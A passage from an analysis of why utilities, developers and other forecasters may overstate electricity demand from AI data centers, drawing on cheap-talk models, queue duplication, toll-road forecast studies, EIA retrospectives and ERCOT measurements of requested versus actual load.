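The best plan is therefore the 80th percentile, the level that demand has a one-in-five chance of exceeding. Suppose the planner expects demand of 10 GW, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2 GW. The 80th percentile is then 11.7 GW, and a reader would need to discount that total by 14% to recover the planner's expectation. If demand is 8 GW today, the plan implies growth of 3.7 GW while the planner expects 2 GW, so the discount on growth would need to be 46%.

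The margin widens with uncertainty. If the standard deviation doubles to 4 GW, the plan rises to 13.4 GW even though expected demand hasn't changed. Data centers have made demand much harder to predict, so an honest planner's forecast should now exceed their best guess by more than it did ten years ago.

Forecasters do weigh errors this unequally in practice. *Mincer–Zarnowitz quantile and expectile regressions* (2017) estimates that a PC manufacturer gave forecasting too low about four times as much weight as forecasting too high. For the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts, it estimates that forecasting too high got about 1.5 times as much weight as forecasting too low. By the rule above, a forecaster with that weighting would report the 40th percentile.

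For power plants, the ratio depends on growth. RMI, the clean-energy research group formerly called Rocky Mountain Institute, points out that when demand rose every year, a utility that forecast too high only built a few years early. When demand is flat, customers may never need the plant. A planner who treats surplus as cheap is assuming that demand will keep growing, which is the question in dispute.

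The ratio also depends on who pays. If customers bear three quarters of the cost of a surplus while the utility takes all the blame for a shortage, the utility's own ratio is 16 to 1, and it will prefer the 94th percentile, which is 13.1 GW in the example. The margin from 10 to 11.7 GW protects customers, and the additional 1.4 GW protects the utility at their expense. Someone who sees only the published 13.1 GW can't tell how large each part is.

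Some upward adjustments just correct a statistical error. The yearly peak in electricity demand tends to fall on a day that combines extreme weather with an unpredictable jump in use. Ordinary regression accounts for the weather but not the jump. The Brattle Group's *Quantile Regression for Peak Demand Forecasting* found that, across 32 utility zones, ordinary regression underestimated the annual peak by nearly 5% on average.

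### Talk that costs nothing

Before signing a contract, a developer can tell a utility anything about how much power a site will need. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey information, but only coarsely. The speaker in effect reveals a range that contains the truth.

Suppose a site will need between 0 and 1,000 MW, with every value equally likely. The utility wants to prepare exactly as much capacity as the site will need, and the developer wants it to prepare 100 MW more, as room to expand. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the capacity prepared and the capacity it wants. Both sides know all of this, but only the developer knows the site's actual need. If 1,000 MW is rescaled to 1, the developer's bias, *b*, is 0.1.

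Exact statements of demand can't last. If the utility believed every number, a developer that needed 500 MW would claim 600 MW. The utility would learn to subtract 100 MW, the developer would then claim 700 MW, and so on.

Two statements can last, in effect "small" and "large". Call the dividing line *x*. On hearing "small" the utility prepares the average of that range, *x*/2, and on hearing "large" it prepares (1 + *x*)/2. A developer exactly on the line must be indifferent between them, so the amount it wants, *x* + *b*, has to lie halfway:

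*x* + *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], so *x* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, the line is at 0.3, or 300 MW. Developers that need less than that say "small" and get 150 MW, and the rest say "large" and get 650 MW. A developer that needs exactly 300 MW wants 400 MW, which is halfway between the two amounts.

There is no room for a third statement. An equation that Wolitzky (2024) derives for this case in *Lecture 4* implies that each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, here 400 MW. Even if the lowest range had no width, three ranges would take up 0 + 400 + 800 = 1,200 MW, and the scale stops at 1,000. At a bias of 0.25, the dividing line between the two ranges reaches zero. At that bias or higher, every developer says "large", so the utility learns nothing from the statement.

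The utility in this model doesn't overestimate demand on average. It prepares 150 MW in 30% of cases and 650 MW in 70%, which averages 500 MW, the true average. But its typical error (the root mean square) is 176 MW, compared with 289 MW if it had heard nothing and zero if developers were honest. Discounting the requests can't reduce this error, because developers that need 310 MW and 990 MW send the same message. Cheap talk inflates a load forecast only when someone takes the requests literally, which an outside analyst adding them up can easily do.

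Penalties for overstating limit how far a forecaster will overshoot. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* is one of several papers on the cases between claims that carry no penalty for lying and claims that a listener can verify. Suppose a developer gains $1 million for each extra 100 MW that the utility believes. Overstating by 100 MW costs the developer $0.5 million, and the cost rises with the square of the overstatement, so 200 MW costs $2 million. The developer does best to overstate by 100 MW, or by 50 MW if the penalty doubles. A utility that knows both the gain and the penalty can work out the overstatement and subtract it to recover the true figure.

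*Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) presents a model in which even a small penalty can let the listener learn nearly everything, although the reports become heavily inflated. The penalty applies to departures from a private reference point, such as a company's own valuation model, which may be wrong. A developer penalized for departing from its site plan will report the plan more faithfully, but the plan may still assume tenants who never come.

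### A place in several queues

Developers file with several utilities because they don't know at the start which one will offer the best price and the earliest date. It makes sense to file wherever:

fee < chance of using the place × value of the place if used

Suppose a developer plans one 300 MW data center and is considering eight utilities. It puts the chances of choosing each at 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5%. A place in a utility's queue is worth $2 million if the developer uses it.

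| Fee per request | Files where the chance exceeds | Requests | Power requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.5% | 8 | 2,400 MW |
| $250,000 | 12.5% | 3 | 900 MW |
| $500,000 | 25% | 1 | 300 MW |

At the lowest fee, the developer files eight requests for one project, so it appears as eight projects. Each request is honest, because the developer might build at that site. London Economics International quotes a former Texas utility commissioner as saying that when places in the queue are this cheap, "you'll buy queue positions all day long".

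Utilities could correct for this if they knew the odds. If each of the eight multiplied 300 MW by its actual chance of getting the project, their forecasts would add up to 300 MW. If each instead assumed a 50% chance, which might seem cautious to a single utility, the total would be 1,200 MW. London Economics International finds that utilities increasingly weight early requests by probability but have little history to base the weights on. They often can't see one another's lists of proposed projects either. Public interest groups told federal regulators in 2025 that PJM had no way to check whether a project proposed in one member utility's territory was also on another's list.

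The early stage of requesting a connection costs a developer little, because it typically signs a contract only after the utility has told it what the connection will cost and when it will be ready. By then the request may already be in the load forecast.

A developer that has to pay for capacity it reserves but doesn't use may ask for too little. Some utilities counter this by also charging a penalty for drawing more than the contract allows. The developer then faces the planner's problem described above. If unused capacity costs it three times as much as excess use, it will contract for the 25th percentile of its possible needs. If the two cost the same, it will contract for the median, which is the figure a forecaster wants.

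### Forecasting for attention

Consultants, banks and research firms also forecast AI's compute and energy demand, and many of them benefit from publicity. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all have the same information and whose pay depends on both accuracy and publicity. The publicity goes to whoever turns out to be right, and if several forecasters are right, they share it.

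Suppose 100 forecasters care only about publicity, which is shared equally among those who turn out to be right. They all believe that growth in data center demand has a 25% chance of being low, a 50% chance of being moderate and a 25% chance of being high. If they all predict moderate growth, each gets a hundredth of the publicity half the time. A forecaster who alone switched to "high" would get all of it a quarter of the time. Forecasters therefore keep switching until 25 predict low growth, 50 moderate and 25 high. At that point nobody can gain by switching, and the forecasts differ even though all the forecasters agree on the odds.

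*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) adds private information and compares two motives a forecaster might have. Suppose the consensus is 100 GW and a forecaster's own, equally reliable research points to 200 GW. The honest forecast is the average, 150 GW.

A forecaster who wants to look well informed has a reason to publish a lower number than they expect. Readers who trust the forecast will infer from it what the forecaster's research showed, and later compare that with what happened. A forecaster who expects 150 GW therefore wants readers to infer that the research pointed to 150 GW. An honest forecaster with such research would publish 125 GW, so this one does too. Once readers catch on, this stops working, and the forecaster can credibly convey only rough information, such as whether the research pointed above or below the consensus.

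A forecaster who wants to win a contest goes the other way, because fewer rivals will share the prize far from the consensus. With a large number of contestants, the weight on private research is:

*C* = (√(*τ*² + 4*ντ*) − *τ*) / 2*ν*

Here *τ* is the precision of the research and *ν* is the precision of the consensus. When they are equal, *C* is 0.62 and the forecast is 162 GW.

Neither motive raises forecasts on average. If the research had pointed to 50 GW, the honest forecast would be 75 GW and the contestant would publish 69 GW. The forecasts people hear can still be too high if reporters and investors mostly repeat the highest ones. Forecasts themselves can also be too high if clients reward optimism directly. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) adds such a reward to the model and finds that forecasts are then too high on average, and more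 so where public information is poor. Public information about AI's power demand is poor because companies keep many of their site plans and chip orders private.

### Overstatement and optimism

Strategic overstatement is when forecasters publish a number higher than they believe in order to influence others. Optimism bias is a sincere error in the direction the forecaster hopes for. The two can produce identical forecasts. According to Laster and colleagues, a 1990 study by the economist Ito found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned toward outcomes that would help the forecaster's employer. Ito called these "wishful expectations" and couldn't determine whether they were unconscious or deliberate.

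The usual statistical test checks whether a forecaster's errors can be predicted from the forecasts. An honest forecaster who minimizes squared error has errors unrelated to the forecast, because any pattern would be information left unused. When forecasters compete in a contest, their high forecasts tend to be too high and their low ones too low. Using Business Week's surveys of US growth forecasts from 1972 to 2004, Marinovic and colleagues estimated that forecasters gave their own information a weight of 0.27, when the honest weight was 0.13. They note that this result fits sincere overconfidence as well as it fits a contest.

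*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* shows that the standard tests can also barely distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one who minds one kind of error slightly more than another. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* finds that people who don't forecast for a living revise their forecasts too far too, so professional strategy is less likely to explain all of the excessive revision.

Evidence from outside the forecasts is more useful for distinguishing deliberate overstatement from optimism. A company that overstates on purpose should have lower numbers in its internal budgets than in its public presentations, while an optimistic company's numbers should match. An optimistic company will also commit its own money, by ordering equipment early or signing a contract with a large minimum bill. A company that is overstating will try to avoid signing. Internal documents rarely become public,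 though lawsuits and rate cases sometimes reveal them.

Anonymous surveys are another, imperfect test of whether publicity makes forecasts more spread out. Marinovic and colleagues report that, according to people in the industry, forecasters often submit the same numbers to these surveys that they have prepared for publication. When Marinovic and colleagues compared an anonymous survey with a public one, the anonymous forecasts were more spread out, the opposite of what they would expect if publicity caused the spread.

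A deposit should reduce deliberate overstatement almost at once, but it will do much less about optimism, because an optimist expects to get the deposit back. To correct for optimism, a regulator needs a forecast from someone who doesn't share it.

### Reasons to forecast low

Securities law discourages some overstatement by companies with public shareholders, because investors can sue over misleading statements. However, a 1995 US law protects forecasts that carry meaningful warnings, and even without such warnings, investors must prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The law therefore does little to deter executives who sincerely believe their optimistic forecasts, or who make only vague claims about 2030.

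Executives also have a reason to set short-term guidance low. A chip maker that expects to sell $50 billion of chips next quarter can forecast $48 billion and then report that it beat the forecast. This incentive is weaker for long-term forecasts, since it will be years before anyone can compare a ten-year projection with results. The same company could sensibly guide low for the quarter and high for the decade, so a reader who discounted both forecasts would make the quarterly one less accurate.

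A developer that fears local opposition may also give a town a lower figure than it gives a utility.

Some companies that might seem to gain from high forecasts have argued against them. According to London Economics International, Microsoft warned Georgia's regulators in 2024 that over-forecasting data center demand could lead to too much carbon-intensive generation, and asked them to rely mainly on mature projects with firm commitments. An executive of Williams, a gas pipeline company that would profit from new gas plants, said publicly that the industry was counting the same data centers two or three times. Such statements deserve extra weight because they go against at least part of the speaker's interest.

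Finally, some readers already discount the numbers they receive. If a utility halves every request, a developer that needs 300 MW has to ask for 600 MW. A developer that honestly asks for 300 MW gets 150 MW and learns to ask for more next time. Once developers double their requests, the utility's forecast will be about right, and a regulator who halves it again will plan for only 150 MW of the 300 MW needed. Before discounting a forecast, a reader needs to know whether someone has already discounted it.

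### What to look for in the evidence

The most important prediction is that bias should shrink when people lose money if their statements turn out to be wrong. The cleanest test would compare how much power the same developers request for free, how much they contract for, and how much they end up using. If the contracted amounts are much closer to actual use than the requests were, much of the excess in the requests was overstatement or duplicate filing. If developers still use less than they contracted and paid for, optimism is the better explanation, and a forecast that adds up firm commitments will also be too high.

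A penalty deters less when it comes later. To a developer that discounts future money at 10% a year, a $1 million penalty due in five years is worth $620,000 today. In the earlier example, that would raise the developer's best overstatement from 100 MW to 161 MW. Forecasts for distant years should therefore be more inflated than forecasts for next year, even from the same source.

The theory also predicts differences between forecasters. Utilities that earn a return on power plants should forecast more demand than grid operators that own none, provided the permitted return exceeds the cost of capital. Forecasters whose income depends on publicity should disagree more with one another but shouldn't be higher on average. Planners guarding against shortages should publish forecasts that exceed actual demand in a steady majority of years, and by more when demand is uncertain, but their own median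 estimates should be unbiased. If forecasters with no stake in the outcome forecast as much demand as the utilities do, incentives are probably not the main cause of overshooting, and it would be a mistake to discount a forecast based on who published it.

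## Forecasters with different stakes compared

Utilities may overestimate demand because of the profit motive or because of an unexpected recession. The best available way to distinguish these causes is to compare forecasters who answer the same kind of question but gain different amounts from the answer. There are few such comparisons for electricity but more for roads, because some roads charge tolls and others are free.

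### Toll roads and free roads

A company that builds a toll road usually borrows the money and repays it from tolls, so a high traffic forecast helps it win the contract and persuade lenders. A free road earns nothing from its traffic, so its supporters have less to gain from a high forecast, though they may still like one.

Between 2002 and 2005, Robert Bain and colleagues at the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's collected forecasts for 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world. Actual traffic in the first year averaged 77% of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, according to BITRE (2019), the Australian government's transport research bureau. In 2004 Bain's team compared toll roads with free ones and found that traffic averaged 76% of the forecast on toll roads and 96% on free roads. The spread of the errors was about the same in both groups,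 but forecasters overestimated traffic more on the roads that had to earn money.

Bain attributed the tendency to overestimate toll road traffic to optimism bias, according to PPIAF (2022), a World Bank program that advises governments on private infrastructure. But toll roads are also harder to forecast than free roads, because forecasters have to estimate how many drivers will pay to save time. Bain later warned in *Error and Optimism Bias in Toll Road Traffic & Revenue Forecasts* (2011) that some of the bias could come from the models.

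Shadow tolls, which the government pays to the company for each vehicle while drivers pay nothing, could separate the two explanations. The company still gains from a high forecast, but nobody has to guess what drivers will pay. However, Lemp and Kockelman (2009) point out in *Understanding and Accommodating Risk and Uncertainty in Toll Road Projects* that only 4 of the 32 roads in Standard & Poor's first sample had shadow tolls.

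Experience with toll roads affects forecast accuracy at least as much as tolls themselves do. First-year traffic averaged 0.81 of the forecast in countries that already had toll roads and 0.58 in countries that didn't. Companies in both groups had similar reasons to exaggerate, so most of the gap probably comes from forecasters and drivers being new to tolls. Utilities forecasting demand from their first gigawatt-scale data centers are similarly inexperienced.

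The size of the gap between toll and free roads also depends on how one averages. Standard & Poor's took its free-road data from the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, whose own average for 183 mostly free roads was 1.095, not 0.96. Using his average as the baseline widens the gap from 0.20 to about 0.33. Lemp and Kockelman explain why such averages can mislead. If one road gets half the traffic forecast and another gets double, the average ratio of actual to forecast traffic is 1.25, which suggests that forecasts are too low. But the average ratio of forecast to actual traffic is also 1.25, which suggests that they are too high.

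### When a bank pays for the forecast

Standard & Poor's first study also compared forecasts for toll roads alone, according to who had commissioned them. A bank loses money if it lends against traffic that never comes. The other clients were public agencies, interest groups and companies bidding for the road, and many of them benefited from a high number. Lemp and Kockelman report the average ratios of actual to forecast traffic:

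| Project risk | Bank's forecast, first year | Others' forecast, first year | Bank's forecast, once traffic settled | Others' forecast, once traffic settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.80 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| High | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The forecasts prepared for banks as lenders were also too high, but their first-year overshoot was 43% to 50% smaller than that of the other forecasts.

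The gap also narrowed as traffic settled, which took about two years on low-risk roads and eight on high-risk ones. But in a later Standard & Poor's update covering 25 roads, the average ratio rose only from 0.77 in the first year to 0.79 in the fifth.

This is the closest the road data comes to a direct test of whether a forecaster's stake matters, but the sample is small. Splitting 32 roads six ways leaves about five in each group. Standard & Poor's assigned the risk levels with an index whose details it kept secret. Banks may also have chosen to study better roads.

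Some of the gap could arise even if every forecaster were honest. PPIAF (2016) lists the winner's curse as a cause of high forecasts, separate from optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. Suppose five companies bid for a road, each with an unbiased traffic forecast that has a standard deviation of 20%. The highest of the five forecasts will be about 23% too high on average. The company with that forecast can offer the best terms, so it tends to win. Actual traffic would then be about 81% of the winner's forecast (1 / 1.23), close to the 77% that Standard & Poor's found. The same selection could affect data centers, because the developer who pays the most for a site is likely to be the one most optimistic about AI.

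In a few cases the forecaster's pay depended on the forecast. Streetsblog's *The Great Traffic Projection Swindle* (2014) describes a US toll road whose traffic forecaster, Wilbur Smith, stood to get $12 million in contracts if the road's bonds sold. Traffic was between a third and a half of the forecast, and the road declared bankruptcy in 2010. Streetsblog campaigns against highway building and picked a striking example, so the case shows how such a conflict can arise but is weak evidence of how common it is.

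### Rail and road

Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared rail and road forecasts in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects* (2013), first published in 2005. Half of the 183 road forecasts were off by more than 20%, but they were about as likely to be too low as too high. Nine in ten of the 27 rail forecasts were too high, and on average rail lines carried about half the passengers forecast. The difference between road and rail was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001).

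Flyvbjerg argues that promoters of rail lines inflate their forecasts to compete for public money. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013), which covers cost estimates, argues that a whole profession wouldn't stay sincerely optimistic for decades, because its members would learn from their mistakes. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) adds that forecasters don't name optimism as a main cause of their errors.

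The argument from learning is weak because many years can pass between a forecast and the results, and by then different people may be making the forecasts. US utilities overestimated demand year after year in the 1970s, and slow learning alone could have produced that pattern. Asking forecasters whether they were optimistic doesn't settle the matter either, since people are usually unaware of their own optimism, as *Survival of the Unfittest* acknowledges. Rail also differs from road in ways unrelated to the forecasters' stakes. A new rail line needs people to change how they travel, while most new roads serve people who already drive.

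Bain objects more generally to explaining every miss as bias. If toll road traffic averages 23% below forecast, a reader can adjust a forecast of 10,000 vehicles a day to 7,700. But correcting for the forecaster's stake in this way leaves most of the uncertainty, because the ratio of actual to forecast traffic has a standard deviation of 0.26, so actual traffic could still easily be anywhere from 5,100 to 10,300.

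### Stock analysts, finance ministries and laboratory subjects

Stock analysts with different stakes can be compared because they do the same job and study the same companies. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, examined US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Some of the analysts recommending these shares worked for the bank that had managed the offering, and others worked for its rivals. A year later, the shares recommended by rivals' analysts were more than 18 percentage points ahead of those recommended by the managing banks' analysts.

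*Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but that among equally accurate analysts, the optimistic ones had better careers. Optimism counted for more, and accuracy for less, when analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm had underwritten. An employer can therefore end up with optimistic forecasters by promoting people who are sincerely optimistic, without asking anyone to change a forecast.

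Governments gain from optimistic forecasts too, because expected growth makes a budget appear to balance. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found that official growth forecasts in 33 countries were too high by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. The bias was larger in euro-area countries, which had to keep their deficits under a limit. Chile had an independent panel estimate long-run growth, and its official forecasts weren't too optimistic on average.

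In all these cases, people chose their jobs or governments chose their rules, so something other than stake could explain the differences. Experiments avoid this by assigning the stake at random. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people play the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both read the same documents and predicted what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than defendants' when the pairs learned their roles before reading, but only about $6,900 higher when they learned them afterward. Most of the bias therefore came from how people read the evidence once they knew which side they were on.

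In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) asked people to predict wheat prices from charts. Those who would earn more from high prices predicted higher prices than those who would earn more from low ones, and larger rewards for accuracy didn't reduce the bias. The participants had nobody to persuade, so the bias came from optimism rather than strategy. The experiments show that a stake can bias an honest forecast, but results from students with a few dollars at stake are a poor guide to the size of the bias at a utility.

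### A forecaster with little to gain

The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, sells no electricity, and by law no other government official has to approve its forecasts. Its Annual Energy Outlook projects electricity sales decades ahead. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the projections in editions since 1994 with actual results. The projections of electricity sales missed by 7.4% on average, and 70.5% were too high.

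The EIA's figures make possible a comparison with the 12 western utilities that overestimated demand after 2003:

| Forecaster | Growth forecast, per year | Actual growth, per year | Error in total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 western utilities, plans from 2003 to 2007 | 1.6% | about 0% | 7.5% |
| EIA, 2006 edition, for 2006 to 2014 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 7.1% |

The EIA had almost nothing to gain, yet it made nearly the same mistake as companies that earn a return on power plants. The result doesn't depend on choosing the 2006 edition, since the forecasts in the 2003 to 2007 editions were all between 6.4% and 10.3% too high for the same nine years.

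Much of the EIA's error came from overestimating economic growth. Its 2006 forecast assumed that the US economy would grow 3.1% a year from 2005 to 2014, but it grew 1.6% a year. The EIA buys its economic projections from an outside firm, as most of the utilities did.

The comparison is imperfect because the EIA covers the whole country and the utilities only part of the West. The EIA also assumes that laws won't change, which pushes its projections up, because new laws have tended to make appliances and buildings more efficient. If that assumption accounts for two percentage points of the EIA's error, then two points of the utilities' error may be due to something the EIA doesn't share, such as a stake. A stake could explain a few points of the utilities' error, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

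The EIA has erred in both directions. Its 1994 forecast for 2007 was 10.5% too low, and its 2002 forecast for 2020 was 32% too high. Like the utilities, it was slow to notice when growth changed.

A long run of errors in one direction doesn't prove that a forecaster has a stake in the outcome. Almost 98% of the EIA's projections of coal-fired power since 2007 were too high, by an average of nearly half, which could look like a bias toward the coal industry. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes coal's faster-than-projected decline mainly to cheap shale gas and environmental rules.

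Forecasters without a stake can also disagree widely. In *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, Joskow (2003) reviewed two 1979 studies of America's energy future, by teams at the research institute Resources for the Future and the Ford Foundation. He concluded that the studies had "stood the test of time very well", though he was writing for a collection honoring the two team leaders. Yet the economists Hudson and Jorgenson, who also had nothing to sell, made a forecast in the 1970s that was over 60% too high for 2000.

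### Utilities that earn no profit

A city-owned utility has no shareholders, so it gains less from building plants than an investor-owned one. Two of the 12 western utilities, Los Angeles's and Seattle's, are city-owned. They overestimated annual growth in energy use by an average of 0.75 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for the 10 investor-owned utilities. Their errors in total energy averaged 5.5%, compared with 8.9%.

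We would expect this pattern if profit inflates forecasts, but two utilities are too few to show that it does. Both are among the four utilities with the smallest overestimates of growth, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Both also serve large, built-up coastal cities, where planners had less reason to expect rapid growth than in Nevada or New Mexico.

The reactors in Washington State are a strong counterexample. The public utilities that backed them earned no return for shareholders, yet their region's forecasts were among the worst on record. Public managers may want to build for other reasons, such as fear of shortages or pride in a growing system.

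### Forecasts of AI demand since 2022

So far, we can compare forecasters of AI demand only by how much they have revised their numbers. In April 2025 the IEA, which sells no power, projected that the world's data centers would use 945 TWh in 2030. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projected about 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, 6% more. US utilities' forecast of five-year growth in peak demand rose almost sevenfold between 2022 and 2025.

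The contrast is smaller than it seems because the IEA's figure is a total and the utilities' figure is growth. In 2022 the utilities expected peak demand to rise 3% over the next five years, and in 2025 they expected it to rise 20%. Relative to demand at the time, their forecast of the total therefore rose by about 17%. The utilities' figure also covers homes and factories, while the IEA's covers only data centers.

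Timing explains more of the difference. The utilities made their 2022 forecasts before the AI boom, while the IEA published its 945 TWh forecast well into it and so had less to correct.

The EIA was slow to respond as well. Its 2025 outlook was the first in seven editions to substantially change its projection of electricity demand, according to Synapse Energy's *AEO 2025 highlights the importance of federal-level electricity policies*. A utility that raised its forecast in 2023 may have been exaggerating, or may have seen the requests for power before federal forecasters did.

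The EIA's short-term forecasts show growth, though much less than the utilities expect. In April 2026 the agency projected that US electricity use would rise by 4.4% between 2025 and 2027, largely because of data centers, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026).

### Warnings from people who would gain from high forecasts

Microsoft and an executive of the pipeline company Williams have both warned about inflated demand forecasts, although high forecasts could benefit them. In *The AI bubble may be showing up in an unexpected place*, Levy (2025) reports more such warnings. Igal Feibush, who runs a data center developer in Pennsylvania, said the vast majority of proposed projects will fall through because many of their backers don't know what it takes to build a data center. The Data Center Coalition, which represents companies such as Google and Meta,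 has urged regulators to ask utilities for more information about their forecasts.

A warning that forecasts are badly inflated can be strong evidence when it comes from someone who benefits from high forecasts. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that they are badly inflated. An environmental group might give this warning 90% of the time if they are and 70% of the time if they aren't, so hearing it from the group should raise the reader's estimate only to 56%. A gas executive might give the same warning 30% of the time if they are and 5% of the time if they aren't, which would raise the estimate to 86%.

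But that assumes the reader picked the executive before knowing what he would say. Reporters look for surprising quotes. If 50 executives each have a 5% chance of giving the warning when it is false, the chance that at least one does is 92%. A reader who knows only that some executive gave the warning should raise their estimate that it is true only from 50% to 52%. A survey of all the executives would be much stronger evidence than a handful of quotes.

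Some of these warnings also serve the interests of the companies making them. An established developer benefits if utilities reject speculative projects, because its own projects move up the queue. Google and Meta can easily prove that they have the money to build, which a small rival may not be able to do. Microsoft buys a lot of electricity and would help pay for any unneeded power plants. These companies gain from a high forecast of overall AI demand, but they also gain when utilities doubt everyone else's projects. Their warnings are better evidence that the queue contains weak projects than that total demand will fall short of forecasts.

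Vincent Sorgi, the chief executive of the utility company PPL, told investors that the data center projects in its territory "are real". PPL's Pennsylvania utility expects them to more than triple its peak demand by 2030. Sorgi's assurance is weak evidence, because one would expect a utility executive to say the projects are real whether or not they are. PPL also said that the projects in its forecast have contracts, often with commitments of tens of millions of dollars. That statement is stronger evidence because regulators can check it.

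Joseph Bowring, who heads the independent monitor of PJM's market, has less to gain either way. He told Levy that the forecasts include speculation, but that "nobody really knows" how much.

### The critics' own stakes

People who call the forecasts inflated often have a stake too. London Economics International was working for a group that fights new gas plants when it checked US data center forecasts against the world's supply of chips, and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance campaigns against monopoly utilities. Bain recommended independent reviews of traffic forecasts, which would create work for consultants like him.

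Critics' estimates warrant the same scrutiny as utilities' forecasts, because critics also have a stake in the result. Their stake tends to affect what they study more than how they calculate. A client that opposes gas plants will pay for a report on whether forecasts are too high, but is unlikely to pay for one on the years when they were too low. Someone who reads many such reports can therefore get a distorted picture even if every number in them is correct.

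Readers can account for a forecaster's stake by separating the parts of a report that anyone can check from the parts that rest on judgment. A calculation from public data on chip sales is equally sound whoever paid for it, but readers have reason to ask who is making a claim that developers will cancel half of their projects, since that claim depends on the person's judgment.

### How much of the overshoot comes from stake

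A forecaster's stake seems to matter most for single projects that need outside funding. First-year traffic on toll roads fell short of forecasts by 10 to 25 percentage points more when someone other than a bank had commissioned the forecast. This extra shortfall is a little under half of the total, and some of it is probably due to the winner's curse. The rest also appears in forecasts commissioned by banks, so the difference in stake between banks and other clients can't explain it.

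The effect of a stake seems much smaller in utilities' forecasts of total demand. The EIA overestimated growth after 2006 by about as much as the western utilities did, so the utilities' stake can explain at most a few percentage points of the total. A few points can still matter for growth. If a utility forecasts 20% growth and its stake has added three points to the total, the growth forecast needs a 15% discount.

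US utilities forecast 166 GW of growth in demand by 2030. About 90 GW of that comes from data centers, and much of the data center figure starts as requests from developers who, like toll-road companies, need to convince lenders and tenants. The other 76 GW comes from homes, factories and other ordinary uses, which utilities forecast much as the EIA does. A correction for forecasters' stakes should therefore apply mostly to the 90 GW from data centers.

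## Data center power requests compared with the load that arrived

The large-load requests behind the utilities' 90 GW can exceed the load that arrives, because a developer may never build the site, may open it late, or may draw less power than it requested. Texas has measured all three. Ohio and Indiana provide a different kind of evidence, because utilities there began charging developers for requests that never become load.

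### What Texas measured

Texas utilities report planned large loads to the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), in two categories. The first covers projects with a financial commitment and a contract signed by all parties. The second covers projects whose developers haven't signed a contract, but which a utility executive vouches for in an "officer letter." A 2023 state law led ERCOT to accept these letters when it plans new power lines.

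Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, told ERCOT's board that utilities expected new data centers to add 78 GW by 2030, up from 30 GW in the previous year's forecast. Some of the increase came from a wider survey, because 17 utilities responded instead of 7. The three executives then compared earlier requests with what had happened:

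- Large loads due in 2022 to 2024 started about 220 days late on average.
- Data centers due in those years drew 49.8% of the power they had requested.
- Of the officer-letter load due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) gives the average delay as 180 days instead of 220. It also explains that the 49.8% figure compares each site's highest use with its request, so data centers' quiet hours don't explain why it is low.

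ERCOT applied the 49.8% to tens of gigawatts of planned data centers but measured it on a much smaller sample. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) lists 2,805 MW of approved data centers as of February 2025, with a highest observed use of 1,397 MW. That is 49.8% of the approved amount, so these are very likely the same sites. (The slide prints 50.2%, apparently the unused share.) The list excludes areas served by city-owned utilities and cooperatives. Neither presentation gives the number of sites, but at 50 to 100 MW each there would be roughly 30 to 55. The 78 GW of planned data centers is 28 times as large as this sample.

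### Whether the sites were still filling up

Owners add servers gradually, so a site that opened a few months before ERCOT's measurement could draw far less power than it requested and still fill up later. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, studied meter readings from 54 Texas sites through August 2025. ERCOT supplied the readings, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper. Peak use rose for one to two years and then leveled off at an average of 40% to 50% of the authorized connection. Measuring later would therefore probably not have raised ERCOT's 49.8% by much.

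A quarter of the cloud computing sites took at least 446 days from first drawing power to starting work, so a few of the newest sites in ERCOT's sample may have been almost empty.

A bigger problem is that the leveling-off appears in data from sites with at least 4.5 years of operation, which must have opened by early 2021, before the AI boom. Only 6 of the 54 sites were large AI data centers, and 13 mined cryptocurrency. AI data centers may run closer to their limits because their chips are too expensive to leave idle, but Texas has little data on them yet.

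Newer figures cover all large loads, including crypto mines. By June 2026, ERCOT (2026) had approved 8,926 MW to start drawing power. Each site's highest use that month adds up to 3,966 MW, or 44% of the approved load. Two months earlier, ERCOT (2026) had counted 5.9 GW as energized and another 3.2 GW as approved but not yet operating, which would put the operating share at 65%. The two counts probably define operating load differently, and 50% is a rough midpoint for a reader who wants a single percentage.

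### From measurements to a discount

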